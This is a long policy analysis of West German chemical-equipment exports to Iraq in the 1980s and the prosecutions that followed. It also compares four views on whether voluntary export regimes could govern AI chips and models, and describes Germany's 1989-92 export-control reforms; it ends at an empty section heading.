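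Karl Kolb, a company in Dreieich near Frankfurt, sold laboratory and chemical equipment, especially to developing countries, and by its own account had traded with Iraq for more than 30 years. Its affiliate Pilot Plant took on larger contracts that included construction and training. The two companies had some of the same owners and managers and shared an office block in Dreieich and a house in Baghdad, though Kolb's managers insisted that the companies were separate.

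A pilot plant is larger than a laboratory set-up and smaller than a full factory. Helmut Maier, who had managed both companies, told the newspaper that they had sold four pilot plants for Samarra and that his engineers had serviced them under warranty until late 1987. The auditors of 1984 had instead counted seven glass laboratory plants since 1975 and two plants for making pesticide ingredients. The government gave these figures to the Greens in parliament in a written answer, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Herstellung chemischer Waffen im Ausland mit chemischen Anlagen deutscher Firmen* (1984). The count came from the companies' own records, and workers in Iraq were still assembling the latest deliveries at the time.

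Maier denied that anyone made weapons at Samarra. He said that each plant had more than 50 flanged connections and that it would be foolish to make chemical weapons in a plant whose joints were not welded. An engineer who had overseen the assembly added that the components were ordinary and could leak. Bernd Herrmann, Kolb's chief representative in Iraq, had been inside while the plant was running and argued that he would have died if it had been making nerve gas.

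The Christian Science Monitor put these points to an anonymous consultant to the US government. He replied that the chemicals used at Samarra became lethal only when workers mixed them in the last step. Until then, he said, they behaved like many other industrial chemicals, so the joints did not need welding. He added that operators elsewhere had made large amounts of nerve agent and survived.

Maier had also stressed that the plants were fairly small. Using the dimensions of the main components, which Kolb provided, the consultant calculated that Iraq had the capacity to make at least 600 tons of nerve agent a year. Actual output of all chemical agents, including mustard, averaged only about 350 tons a year between 1981 and 1991. Even so, a capacity anywhere near 600 tons was significant.

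By January 1982, at least one person in the trade apparently had no doubt that Iraq's goal was nerve gas. According to MERIP, Joachim Schulz, the head of a Frankfurt consultancy, refused for that reason when Kolb asked him to sell technical expertise to Iraq. *Der Spiegel* did not publish his remarks until October 1990, after the affair had become a scandal.

### The licence rule of August 1984

Before August 1984, West German law required a licence for chemical equipment only if it was "specially designed" for making chemical warfare agents. Because Kolb sold its equipment from a catalogue, the government did not consider the equipment specially designed. Kolb therefore needed no licence, and officials saw no reason to check what the equipment could do before export. But engineers can build a special-purpose plant from ordinary parts, and an official who considers the parts one by one will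 not notice.

The government had grounds for suspicion. In 1991 it told parliament that it had known since 1982 that Iraq was working on chemical weapons. It also said that in 1984 the United States had reported Iraqi purchases of nerve gas equipment from a German company. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency, relying on press reports, dated the first warning about Kolb itself to 1981. The *New York Times* made the American allegation public in March 1984. That month Dieter Backfisch, a manager at Pilot Plant, reportedly told a Frankfurt newspaper that he could not rule out the use of his company's equipment to make poison gas.

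Yet the government told parliament in April, and again in the written answer of July, that the plants could not make nerve gas without elaborate additional equipment. It said it had no sign that anyone was supplying such equipment. But by September it had admitted, in another answer, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Bemühungen um Inspektion chemischer Anlagen im Irak* (1984), that it had not been able to establish exactly what the plants did. It was negotiating with Iraq for German experts to visit Samarra, which required Iraqi consent.

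By then the government had changed the rules twice. From 15 May 1984 exporters needed a licence for five chemicals, including thiodiglycol, used to make mustard gas, and phosphorus oxychloride, used to make tabun. On 6 August the government extended the requirement to certain chemical plants and told parliament that any further deliveries by Kolb would need a licence. A White House report of September 1991, reprinted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Iraq Special Weapons* (1991), describes the August rule as aimed especially at Kolb's exports to Samarra.

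Pilot Plant's owners went to court, arguing that the restrictions were too broad and that the government had applied them illegally. Maier said that under such a rule, exporting a coffee cup would be illegal because he could use it to mix chemicals. The objection was serious because West German companies had a constitutional right to export, which the government could limit only in certain circumstances. A financial court in Kassel ruled for the company, and the government appealed.

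In late 1988, more than four years after the government issued the rule, it was unclear whether the rule was valid. The 1991 White House report still recorded the case as a victory for Kolb, although the German cabinet had by then tightened the definition of a controlled plant. Pilot Plant had gone into liquidation in 1985, and the company blamed the uncertainty created by the government's investigation.

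American officials had more freedom to act. In March 1984 US customs impounded 74 drums of potassium fluoride, an ingredient of sarin, at Kennedy airport in New York. They held the drums until the government banned such shipments to Iraq.

In the missile trade, H+H had to lie about the purpose of its goods to get them past the BAW. Kolb and Pilot Plant, by contrast, could openly dispute whether the state was entitled to demand a licence. A bigger or more suspicious licensing office would not have settled that dispute.

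### Other suppliers and the Australia Group

Belgium had the same gap, as it did not require a licence for thiodiglycol. In 1983 the American company Phillips Petroleum shipped 500 tonnes of the chemical to Iraq from its plant at Tessenderlo. A Dutch trading firm, KBS Holland, negotiated the sale and collected the chemical at the factory gate. Manufacturers also use thiodiglycol in textile printing and ballpoint ink, and Phillips said it had seen no reason for suspicion. A year later, after reports of Iraqi gas attacks, the company refused a second order of about the same size.

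The Netherlands restricted chemical exports but punished a breach lightly. In 1985 Dutch officials raided Melchemie, a small trading firm in Arnhem, and reportedly found records of chemical sales to Iraq that included phosphorus oxychloride, which the government had banned from export. In 1986 Melchemie was fined 100,000 guilders, about $50,000, and warned that it could be closed for a year if it broke the law again. When The Christian Science Monitor published its investigation, Melchemie was the only Western company that had been prosecuted for breaking chemical export laws.

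German companies were still the largest group of suppliers. Iraq named its suppliers in a 1998 declaration to UN weapons inspectors, and Fuchshuber (2003), in *Die Chemie stimmt*, counted 14 German companies among the 35 main ones. The Netherlands and Switzerland had three each. The press got the list from a lawyer who was suing the companies, but a spokesman for the UN inspectors said he had no reason to doubt it.

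The Australia Group, the regime for this trade, began by controlling chemicals. In late 1988 Western countries still had almost no controls on equipment for making chemical weapons, which a diplomat who specialised in chemical disarmament called "the soft spot". West Germany's rule on chemical plants predated the regime by ten months and was stricter than what most of the country's partners had. For missiles, however, the common list came first and German law caught up later.

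When only one country controls a piece of equipment, the trade can move to other countries instead of stopping. Investigators later found documents suggesting that, after the law changed, exporters used firms in Austria and France to stage sham exports and avoid the German licence requirement. If those two countries had controlled the same equipment, the exporters would have gained nothing from the detour.

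### Water Engineering Trading

WET ran its business with Iraq from a four-room office near the port of Hamburg. According to its lawyer, Thomas Marx, it sold Iraq more than $11 million of machinery and equipment between 1984 and late 1987, as well as tons of chemicals. Marx acknowledged that the managers knew they needed permission and shipped the goods anyway. He said they did so for commercial reasons, because approval could take 12 months. The BAW was overloaded, so the complaint about delays is believable. But the managers also had fairly little to fear. Marx thought a hefty fine was more likely than the maximum sentence of three years in prison.

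Some of the sales may have been legal. One of WET's chemicals, phosphorus trichloride, is an ingredient of nerve agents but was not among the five chemicals that the government placed under control in May 1984. West Germany did not control exports of all 50 chemicals on the Australia Group's list to every country until February 1990. To prove an offence, prosecutors had to show that a shipment broke the rules in force on the day it left.

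Estimates of what WET delivered come largely from *Der Spiegel*, as reported by MERIP. They include at least 58 tons of ingredients for tabun, and machinery for a poison gas plant at Falluja that was to produce 17.6 tons a day. The daily figure more likely refers to ingredients, which Iraq did make at Falluja, than to finished poison gas. At that rate, the plant would have matched all the poison gas Iraq made between 1981 and 1991 in about 220 days.

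WET's defence in 1988 was much like Kolb's. Marx said none of its goods were designed for making chemical weapons. Peter Leifer, one of the owners, said a supplier could never know how a customer would use an item, and compared buying a valve to buying a car. When Marx went to Baghdad and asked what had happened to the goods, the Iraqis told him it was none of his business.

This defence did not hold up. Leifer confessed after his arrest in 1990. The prosecutors alleged in 1991 that WET's founders had planned a bomb factory for Iraq and had hidden essential details of the project from their employees. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Probe Confirms German Role in Iraq's Chemical Weapons Buildup*, they also said that WET had delivered an installation for screwing together 122 mm rockets, which, unlike a valve, has no obvious civilian use.

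MERIP also repeats a report that Leifer had been an agent of the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, since 1986. If so, the BND had a source inside WET while the company was shipping goods to Iraq without licences. Hippler also suggests that WET itself may have been a kind of BND front, but he offers no direct evidence.

### From the raids to the Darmstadt trial

The Society for Threatened Peoples, a human rights group, publicly accused the suppliers before the authorities did. In April 1987 it blamed Kolb and Pilot Plant for the deaths of thousands of civilians in Iraq's Kurdish regions. The society reports in *German poison gas firms must also be brought to justice!* that a court in Bonn twice forbade it to repeat the accusation, under threat of a 500,000 DM fine. A higher court in Cologne lifted the ban on 11 January 1988.

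By that time a criminal investigation was under way. On 25 November 1987 investigators searched 29 people and companies, and they needed a truck to carry away the files of Kolb and Pilot Plant. A year later they had 38 suspects, according to the government's interim report, *Zwischenbericht über den Stand der staatsanwaltschaftlichen Ermittlungen wegen des Verdachts illegaler Ausfuhren* (Deutscher Bundestag, 1988). The companies under investigation included Preussag, a large industrial group in Hanover, which later said its chemicals had been for treating water. Two prosecutors in Darmstadt ran the case, and a third helped for part of the time.

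The experts whom the prosecutors approached all thought they could very probably show that the plants were capable of making chemical weapons, but would struggle to show that they were "specially designed" for it, as the export list required. In November 1990 the government reported, in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Militärische Belieferung des Irak* (1990), that the main expert had eventually found the plant to be specially designed for producing poison gas. Several German companies had contributed to the plant. The government defended its 1984 reassurances as a fair account of what it had known then.

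On 12 March 1991 the Darmstadt prosecutors charged 11 former employees of WET, Kolb and Pilot Plant over exports worth 30 million DM. They had gathered information from more than 300 witnesses. The White House report gives a different count, 12 people and Preussag, but the German government confirmed the figure of 11 in 2010. Its answer of that year, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entschädigung der Opfer des Giftgas-Massakers von Halabja 1988* (2010), sets out what happened to all 22 people whom prosecutors had investigated over the poison gas exports:

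| Outcome | People |
|---|---|
| Prosecutors dropped the investigation without charges | 11 |
| Court refused to open a trial because the time limit for prosecution had passed | 1 |
| Court acquitted the defendant | 3 |
| Court imposed a suspended prison sentence (21, 18 and 6 months) | 3 |
| Case ended under a provision for less serious offences, which usually involves a payment | 2 |
| Case ended because the time limit passed during the proceedings | 2 |

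The authorities had briefly detained seven company employees in 1990, but none of the sentences sent anyone to prison. The last proceedings ended in 1996, according to the members of parliament who asked the question. The government gave neither names nor the courts' reasons, so it is unclear whether the acquittals depended on the design of the plants, the disputed rule of 1984 or what the defendants knew. Fuchshuber reports that the court acquitted three Kolb employees in 1994. A representative of another company, called Ludwig Hammer, told him that the company had been cleared at the same trial. That is hard to reconcile with a total of three acquittals, unless the representative meant a case that the court had dropped.

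Delay helped some defendants. More than three years passed between the first searches and the charges, and three of the 11 people charged escaped a verdict because time ran out.

A Dutch court punished a supplier far more severely, sentencing the businessman Frans van Anraat in December 2005 to 15 years in prison for complicity in war crimes because he had sold Iraq chemicals for mustard gas. JURIST's *Dutch court rules Kurd gassing genocide, convicts businessman of war crimes complicity* (2005) reports that the court acquitted him of complicity in genocide. The German prosecutors had brought charges only under foreign trade law, which punished exporting without a licence. Their cases therefore depended heavily on the wording of the export list, whereas a charge of complicity depends mainly on what the seller knew about how the goods would be used.

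The German government maintained in 2010 that Iraq alone was responsible for the March 1988 gas attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja, which killed about 5,000 people. In 2018, two survivors sued several German companies for complicity in genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity.

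## Four views of whether a voluntary regime could govern AI

People who argue about AI exports rarely mention the German sales to Iraq, though these are an obvious test case for AI controls. They draw mainly on the American controls on chips for China, which Washington introduced on its own in October 2022. Their positions fall roughly into four camps: some want binding national laws that reach abroad, some want to keep the existing regimes, some want a smaller group of producers to write its own rules, and some think export control is the wrong instrument for AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, grouped the positions in a similar way but called such groupings crude, because the same person may support controls on chips and oppose other controls. Two of the sources below bring up Iraq in other ways, but none discusses H+H, Kolb or WET, so one can only infer what they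 would make of those cases.

### Binding law with reach abroad

Chris McGuire thinks that governments cannot leave enforcement to willing allies and companies. He worked on technology controls in the Biden White House and is now a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. His testimony to a House subcommittee, *Protecting the Foundation* (2025), deals with the machines that make chips. Three American companies, one Dutch and one Japanese together hold 80 to 85 per cent of the world market for these machines. The advanced Dutch and Japanese machines need components that only American firms make. McGuire concludes that nobody can produce advanced chips without American technology, which lets the United States apply its law to factories abroad.

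The legal instrument is the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods that foreign companies make with American technology, software or equipment. In a podcast debate, Mallaby's *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working* (2026), McGuire recalled that the first Trump administration used the rule in 2020 to stop the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC from supplying Huawei, a Chinese electronics company. The Biden administration then used the same logic to deny certain chips to China as a whole.

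Washington relied more on negotiation for chipmaking machines. Japan and the Netherlands agreed to restrict sales to China, but the gaps in their restrictions are McGuire's main evidence against relying on agreement. Both countries still let their companies sell less advanced machines to China's most advanced chip factories. Dutch and Japanese engineers can service equipment there, which American engineers may not do, and both countries leave most components unrestricted. As a result, he says, the leading Chinese chipmaker SMIC has kept its best factory running and expanding without any American supplies, while American companies have lost sales to Dutch and Japanese competitors.

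At the time of the hearing, the United States exempted 33 allied countries, including both of these, from its extraterritorial rules on the equipment. McGuire would suspend the exemptions until the allies' restrictions fully match the American ones. He told the subcommittee that such controls would be "nearly impossible for any company to design around", according to Medill on the Hill's *House Committee Warns Export Control Loopholes Are Accelerating China's Chipmaking* (2025). The idea has support in government. Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler accused allies of "backfilling" sales that American firms had given up and threatened to act alone, according to van Gerven's *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs* (2025).

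McGuire is just as doubtful about companies. On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, told senators that he had probably learned around 2025 that some of his company's chips were possibly being smuggled into China. He denied having known that Megaspeed, a Singapore company at the centre of the allegations, was diverting chips, and said he could not be held accountable for whom his customers sold to. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, saw at least a "massive compliance failure" at Nvidia and a warning against "outsourcing export control enforcement to private companies". Investigators have yet to determine what Nvidia knew, but McGuire's argument does not depend on it, because a seller that checks its customers carelessly can let through as many chips as one that cheats. John Moolenaar, a Republican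 congressman, similarly urged BIS to make sure that chipmakers investigate their customers properly, in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar AI Chipmaker End User Restrictions Undermined by Loopholes*.

However, binding law also depends on a government that wants to apply it. In May 2025 the Commerce Department stopped enforcing a Biden-era rule on AI exports. For a year it left unclear whether American companies still needed a licence to sell chips to Chinese firms' subsidiaries abroad. Jack Burnham, who describes this in FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), complains that the guidance issued in place of the rule lacked binding restrictions, but the department had the legal power to impose them throughout. In the podcast, McGuire himself called the second Trump administration's policy incoherent: the administration blocked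 Nvidia's H20 chip for China in April 2025, reversed itself in July, and in December agreed to the sale of the more powerful H200 to China. He now welcomes a bill that would write a ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months. Congress can restrict which chips an administration licenses, but it would find it much harder to make officials investigate diversion.

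McGuire would probably see the BAW's treatment of H+H as an extreme case of outsourced enforcement, because officials took the word of an exporter half owned by its customer. His remedy fits the case less well. West German law was already binding, and a court convicted H+H's owners under it. Accounts of the case also mention no American technology in the flow-forming machines, so a rule like the one for chips would not have given Washington authority over them.

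### Keeping the regimes as a common standard

Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI defend the existing regimes as a source of guidance rather than a means of enforcement. In their view, the regimes matter because members and many non-members use the regimes' lists, guidelines and advice on good practice as the main reference for their own laws. The European Union bases its common rules for arms and dual-use goods on the lists, which encourages other countries to adopt them. A government that abandoned the regimes would therefore have less outside help in evaluating new technologies, and its rules would gradually diverge from those of its trading partners.

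Bromley and Maletta also think that the regimes' control lists are legitimate because they do not single out any country. India and Mexico once suspected the regimes of keeping advanced technology from them, but later sought to join one or more. By contrast, the United States has aimed its chip controls at China and used them as leverage in trade talks, and China has retaliated by restricting critical minerals. Bromley and Maletta fear that such exchanges destroy the trust on which cooperation depends and add to the work of licensing and enforcement offices that are already stretched.

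They concede that the regimes are in trouble, mainly because Russia vetoes new entries on the lists. But they point out that governments have used Wassenaar meetings to discuss controls on semiconductors, quantum computers and 3D printing, and have then adopted the controls nationally or through the EU. Members can therefore use a deadlocked regime to prepare common rules that it cannot adopt. They also note that proposals for rival arrangements have won little support, which they take as evidence of the regimes' unique role. This is weaker evidence than the Wassenaar discussions, because governments may have other reasons not to build an alternative, such as a shortage of officials or fear of Chinese retaliation.

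Bromley and Maletta want the United States to return to the regimes' work. In March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings. Bromley and Maletta also suggest that members reconsider China's stalled applications to join the Australia Group, the MTCR and Wassenaar, hoping that membership would bring Chinese controls closer to the agreed standards. Admitting China would be a drastic step for AI chips, because China is the main target of the American controls and, as a Wassenaar member, could block new entries on the list just as Russia does. Both writers mention semiconductors only as one technology among several and do not discuss model weights.

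The chemical trade with Iraq supports their argument fairly well, because exporters apparently evaded West Germany's 1984 rule by going through Austria and France, which a common list might have prevented. The missile trade supports it less, because H+H kept supplying Iraq for another year after West Germany had the MTCR's list in its national law by August 1989.

Defenders of the regimes could reply that governments often repair such institutions after a failure. CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?*, a 2023 article, is one of the few works that bring Iraq into a discussion of AI. It says the discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme led to the Additional Protocols, stricter agreements between states and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the charity Longview Philanthropy, told CyberScoop that the nuclear control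 systems "started off really weak and have gotten better over time". The MTCR's members also repaired their regime by widening its scope and later requiring catch-all controls. But the IAEA already had a treaty and inspectors to build on, which the MTCR still lacks.

### A smaller group of technology producers

Kevin Wolf was the assistant secretary of commerce for export administration under President Obama and now practises trade law. In 2022 he and Emily Weinstein, a colleague at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposed a fifth regime for a core group of allies. Wolf restated the case to the Senate in February 2023 in *Plurilateral Controls and a New Export Control Regime Are Needed*. The new regime would supplement the existing ones. It would control goods that Russia's membership keeps off their lists, and others that those lists were never meant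 to cover.

Wolf starts from the purpose of the old regimes, whose members list goods with a recognisable connection to weapons. The American rules of October 2022 applied to ordinary commercial products several steps removed from weapons: the chips that go into advanced computers, the machines that make the chips, and the parts for those machines. Washington wanted to hold back China's ability to produce advanced computing at all. That purpose is much broader than non-proliferation, and most allied governments have no legal power to pursue it, because they wrote their export laws around the regimes' lists. When European governments restricted trade with Russia in 2022, they had to fit the new export controls into their sanctions laws.

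Wolf then argues that controls imposed by one country lose their effect over time, because they give foreign manufacturers a reason to replace American parts and software, after which American law no longer applies to their products. This is his main disagreement with McGuire, who wants to expand the extraterritorial rules. McGuire cites an estimate by the head of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, that China would need 10 to 15 years to match those machines. But Wolf is worried about companies in allied countries replacing American parts, which might take less time. He also doubts that such rules can reach AI software, data or algorithms, for which he sees no American chokepoint.

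The alternative is plurilateral controls, which are matching rules that like-minded states adopt outside the consensus regimes. Wolf's examples are the restrictions that more than 30 countries joined the United States in imposing on Russia in 2022, and the deal with the Dutch and Japanese on chipmaking machines. He thinks such cooperation fades unless governments write it into law and keep meeting. Wolf (2024), in *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, warned Washington that allies will join only if they believe the controls serve their own security, and will never join just to help American industry. He would reward members with fewer trade barriers and better market access.

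*Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, also finds the existing regimes too slow and inflexible for controls like those on China. American strategy therefore depends either on allies' ability to act outside the regimes or on US rules that apply in allied countries. Wolf prefers to persuade the allies and McGuire to pressure them, but both want allied governments to adopt matching national laws.

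Wolf reported nine objections that he and Weinstein had heard. Some were practical, such as the shortage of officials to negotiate a new regime and the fear of Chinese retaliation. A more fundamental objection was that a country that joins accepts more restrictions on its own companies, so it may do better to stay out and take the customers American firms have to refuse. Another was that consensus may fade once the original alarm has passed. Wolf accepted that the concerns were valid and thought governments could overcome them, but he left the detailed answers to later work.

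Christopher Ford, a former assistant secretary of state, reached a similar conclusion in *Rethinking Multilateral Controls for a Competitive World* (2022) by considering the regimes separately. He thinks the regimes for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons still make sense, because even rival great powers do not want more countries to have such weapons. Wassenaar and the MTCR, in his view, suit an earlier period, when the major powers traded fairly freely with one another and worried about small "rogue" states. To deal with China and Russia, he would add "sub-regimes", for example one on semiconductors for the United States, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Taiwan and Britain. His model is COCOM, the Cold War committee, though he acknowledges that it had no enforcement mechanism of its own and that the threat of American sanctions helped keep its members in line.

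Iraq is an awkward case for this camp. Ford mentions it as the reason for the Australia Group and as one of the rogue states that the post-Cold War regimes were meant to contain. Yet the MTCR of 1987 was a small group of like-minded technology producers, without Russia or any other rival of the West, and it still did not stop German sales to the kind of buyer Ford has in mind. Wolf could answer with the standards he also proposes for each member's own agencies. Governments would need legal power over unlisted goods and suspicious buyers, enough staff to use it, and ways to share intelligence about violations. Those standards would have addressed several of the BAW's weaknesses much more directly than a change in the MTCR's membership.

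Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes a variant of the producers' group that would offer other countries something in return for accepting controls. He models it on the nuclear bargain, in which states that promise not to build a bomb get help with peaceful nuclear energy. Carnegie describes a broader "strategy of leverage" that would use American AI exports to extract concessions. This strategy appeals to people who promote international standards for AI safety.

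Scharre (2024), in *Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think*, argued that a handful of governments could set the terms of sale for the most advanced chips, because these came from Taiwan and depended on technology from Japan, the Netherlands and the United States. Under the proposal, they would allow sales only to countries that regulate computing hardware. A buyer country would have to keep track of its chips, know who was using them, and make sure that companies trained and ran AI systems safely. Only authorised data centres could acquire large numbers of chips, and only licensed developers could use enough of them to train the most capable models. Scharre also suggested an international computing centre for scientists, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN.

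Scharre had described the reward more fully to CyberScoop the year before. Countries that joined would get easier access to very capable models for peaceful purposes such as scientific research. The weights would stay with the developer, and countries would use the models online so the provider could watch for attempts to make biological weapons. Scharre acknowledged the weak point, saying "All it takes is one person to leak the model". A country that already had a copy would have less reason to accept inspections in return for supervised access.

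LawAI, a legal research institute, has published a similar plan called "Chips for Peace". Member states would regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits widely, and prevent outsiders from undercutting members, partly by denying those outsiders chips and cloud computing. The MTCR has never offered such a bargain. Its members agree on what to withhold, but they don't promise technology to countries that follow the guidelines without joining.

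Robichaud doubted in 2023 that the reward would be worth much. Nuclear energy needs capital and expertise that many countries lack, but he thought the benefits of AI might spread without an agency to distribute them. Events have since strengthened Scharre's side of this argument. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* reports that in 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced AI models. Access has some value as a reward if a government is prepared to withhold it. But the offer must compete with models that anyone can download, and according to McGuire the best of those come from China, which is outside the proposed club.

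Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty while it worked secretly on nuclear weapons, so Scharre would have to accept that a buyer can take the benefits of a bargain and still cheat. He would probably conclude that access has to come with close inspection from the start. UN inspectors could examine Iraq's weapons sites that closely only after Iraq had lost a war.

### Export control as the wrong instrument

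Some critics think that export regimes, voluntary or not, are poorly suited to AI. Sebastian Mallaby, an economics fellow at CFR and the host of the podcast debate with McGuire, makes the fullest case. He supported the chip controls in the *Washington Post* when they were new, but began to doubt them in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek produced an impressive model after more than two years of restrictions.

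One of Mallaby's objections is that companies can evade the controls through smuggling and cloud computing. When he and McGuire spoke, a Chinese company could legally train its models on rented chips in an American data centre, which McGuire admitted was a serious loophole. The administration closed it for large quantities of chips in November 2026, so the objection about cloud computing is now much weaker.

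Mallaby also questioned what the controls achieve even when they work. He put Chinese models three to six months behind American ones and argued that this gap matters less than how quickly businesses and armed forces put AI to use. McGuire replied that the restrictions constrain China more as training needs more chips. He estimated that Huawei would make at most about 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The two claims are compatible, because a country can be very short of chips and still produce good models for a time, partly by training them on the outputs of American ones.

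Mallaby's most original objection is that Washington gave up a chance to work with China by making it the target. In 2022, he argues, the United States could have treated the spread of AI to terrorists and unstable states as the main danger and asked China to help contain it. He proposes that the two countries agree to oppose powerful open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and supply AI to other countries only if they do the same. McGuire answered that China sees arms control as a trick the United States used to defeat the Soviet Union, and that managing AI jointly would be far riskier than keeping a large American lead. Mallaby had just visited China and found company heads and academics there seriously debating how to keep AI under control. That is some evidence of interest, but it does not show that the Chinese government would accept limits.

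Joseph Hoefer (2025), in *AI Export Controls Need A Touch-Up, Not An Overhaul*, puts more weight on allies and trade. He is a government relations strategist in Washington, so his work is closer to lobbying than to research. He warns that sweeping American controls would push companies to move research abroad and allies to develop AI without American technology, and that Washington would then know less about where models were going. He also thinks that the Entity List, the American list of foreign organisations that need special licences, was designed for physical goods and is poorly suited to software developed across several countries. Hoefer gives no example of an ally that has left, and he praises the Biden administration's 2025 rule as a careful balance. But that rule capped exports of computing power to most countries (CNAS, 2025), so even the policy he prefers placed a considerable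 burden on friendly states.

Other critics concentrate on evasion. Benjamin Jensen of CSIS told Congress in May 2025 that the controls had failed to deal with it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Hear Mixed Feedback on How Best to Protect AI Tech Lead* (2025). Foreign Policy (2023) had published the argument that someone who cannot buy chips could steal a high-risk model or download an open one. Lennart Heim, who otherwise favours governing AI through hardware, pointed out to CyberScoop that developers need less computing power for the same result as they find more efficient methods. McGuire made the same point in the podcast and said that the United States had no good answers yet to the prospect of dangerous models small enough to run on a personal computer.

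All of these critics accept some export control. Hoefer would keep strict limits on AI for military use and surveillance, and Mallaby's proposed agreement with China would restrict software more severely than American law does now. Robert Trager, then a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, was sceptical in a more general way. He told CyberScoop that major powers had never agreed to limit a technology they considered vital to their security and could not replace with another weapon.

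These critics would find plenty of support in the Iraqi record, above all in the BAW's overload, since AI is useful in even more industries than machine tools are. But the workload was not fixed, as Germany's later reforms showed. Iraq also still needed H+H's engineers after the machines arrived, and a buyer of AI chips may likewise need replacements and newer chips. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights, and has the code and chips to run them, does not need the supplier again. If the comparison with Iraq holds, it supports the critics more strongly on weights than on chips.

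### What the disagreement turns on

The four camps want different things from export controls, and evidence cannot settle whether keeping ahead of China matters more than keeping models away from terrorists. They also disagree about facts, and the answers to four factual questions would change how practical each proposal is.

One question is what caused the failure in Iraq. If the BAW could have stopped H+H with the powers it already had, better lists and a more select membership would have made little difference. McGuire could take this as proof that governments should not trust one another's enforcement, although his remedy depends on one government's resolve. If gaps in the law were to blame, as they were when Kolb began supplying Samarra, Bromley and Maletta's common lists and Wolf's legal standards both address them.

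The plans of McGuire and Scharre also require officials to know where chips go after the first sale. Officials can do little to enforce a ban on certain buyers, or a condition that a country account for its chips, if they cannot find the chips. American Action Forum maintains that enforcers cannot track chips at scale. If they could, much of the critics' argument about smuggling would no longer apply, and even a voluntary regime would have something definite to check.

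Scharre's reward keeps its value only if companies and governments can prevent both the theft and the publication of model weights. If they cannot, chip controls would still limit which models a country can train and how many copies it can run, but a supplier regime could no longer control who has the models.

It is also uncertain how long supplier states will keep to an agreement that costs their companies sales. Wolf and Weinstein's regime depends most on their continued compliance, because its members would have to keep refusing a very large customer after the initial alarm had passed. McGuire expects American pressure to keep the allies compliant, whereas Wolf expects it to drive their companies away from American technology. The Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking machines are the closest thing to a test so far.

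## Was the regime at fault, or the governments that had to enforce it?

Between 1989 and 1992 Germany rewrote its export law, tripled its licensing staff and sharply raised the penalties for illegal exports, while the MTCR remained a political understanding that nobody could enforce. These national reforms should have improved German controls if weak enforcement caused the failure in Iraq, but made little difference if the cause was the regime's voluntary form. Germany is the closest thing to a before-and-after test, although much else changed in those years. The United States and Britain provide a different test, because their governments had far better information about Iraq's purchases than the BAW did and still approved exports.

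### Germany's reforms

The German government began to tighten its export controls before Iraq invaded Kuwait. The Los Angeles Times' *Bonn Moves to Stem Illegal Exports* (1991) says it did so only after reports in 1989 that a German company, Imhausen, had built a chemical weapons plant for Libya. The article adds that the head of Imhausen received the maximum sentence of three years and would reportedly leave prison several million dollars richer. A White House report (1991) on exports to Iraq gives most of the dates for what followed.

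| Date | Change in German law |
|---|---|
| 15 February 1989 | Cabinet tightens the licence rule for chemical plants and adds plants that could make biological agents |
| 20 July 1990 | Maximum prison term for breaking foreign trade law rises from three years to ten; maximum fine doubles to 1 million DM |
| August 1990 | Germans need a licence to work on foreign missile projects |
| October 1990 | Helping to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, even abroad, carries two to 15 years |
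| 14 February 1992 | Parliament completes the reform, including a separate Federal Export Office |

In March 1992 the Bundesregierung (1992) described the finished export control system to parliament. A catch-all control now required a licence for any goods that the exporter knew were for weapons production in the receiving country. The government explained that buyers had long split their orders into items too small to appear on the international lists. Every exporting company had to make a senior manager or partner personally responsible for its compliance, and had to replace that person after a serious violation. Courts could confiscate the entire proceeds of an illegal sale, so a company could no longer deduct its costs.

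Customs investigators could also tap telephones and open mail at the first signs of a planned offence, if a judge agreed. This was the most controversial part of the reform in a country where people remembered the Gestapo. The cabinet approved the reform in February 1991 and, according to the Los Angeles Times, expected it to become law by early spring, but parliament took another year to pass it.

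The government also hired people to apply the rules. The Bundesregierung reported that about 70 employees had handled export licences before the reform and 228 did so by early 1992, with another 202 posts approved. Payne writes that the staff tripled, citing an English translation of the same report. The customs service's criminal institute grew from 94 employees in 1988 to about 270, and officials audited 1,051 exporting companies in 1991, up from 405 in 1989. Some 2,600 customs officers monitored foreign trade with the help of KOBRA, a new computer system that tracked export licences. BAW officials had never compared H+H's applications with one another. A database made such comparisons much easier, but officials still had to think of making them.

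The drop in workload depends on the year used for comparison. *Germany's Export Control Law in the New Millennium* (Rietz 2002) gives the figures behind the drop from about 1,180 applications per employee to about 74, but the lower number is based on 25,000 applications a year, a decade after the reform. In 1992 the government still counted about 80,000 applications a year, or roughly 350 for each of the 228 employees. Filling the new posts would have cut that to about 190, so the early relief came from hiring. Part of the later fall in applications may be unrelated to stricter controls, since the EU removed most licensing of dual-use trade between its members in the 1990s.

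### Leaks after the reforms

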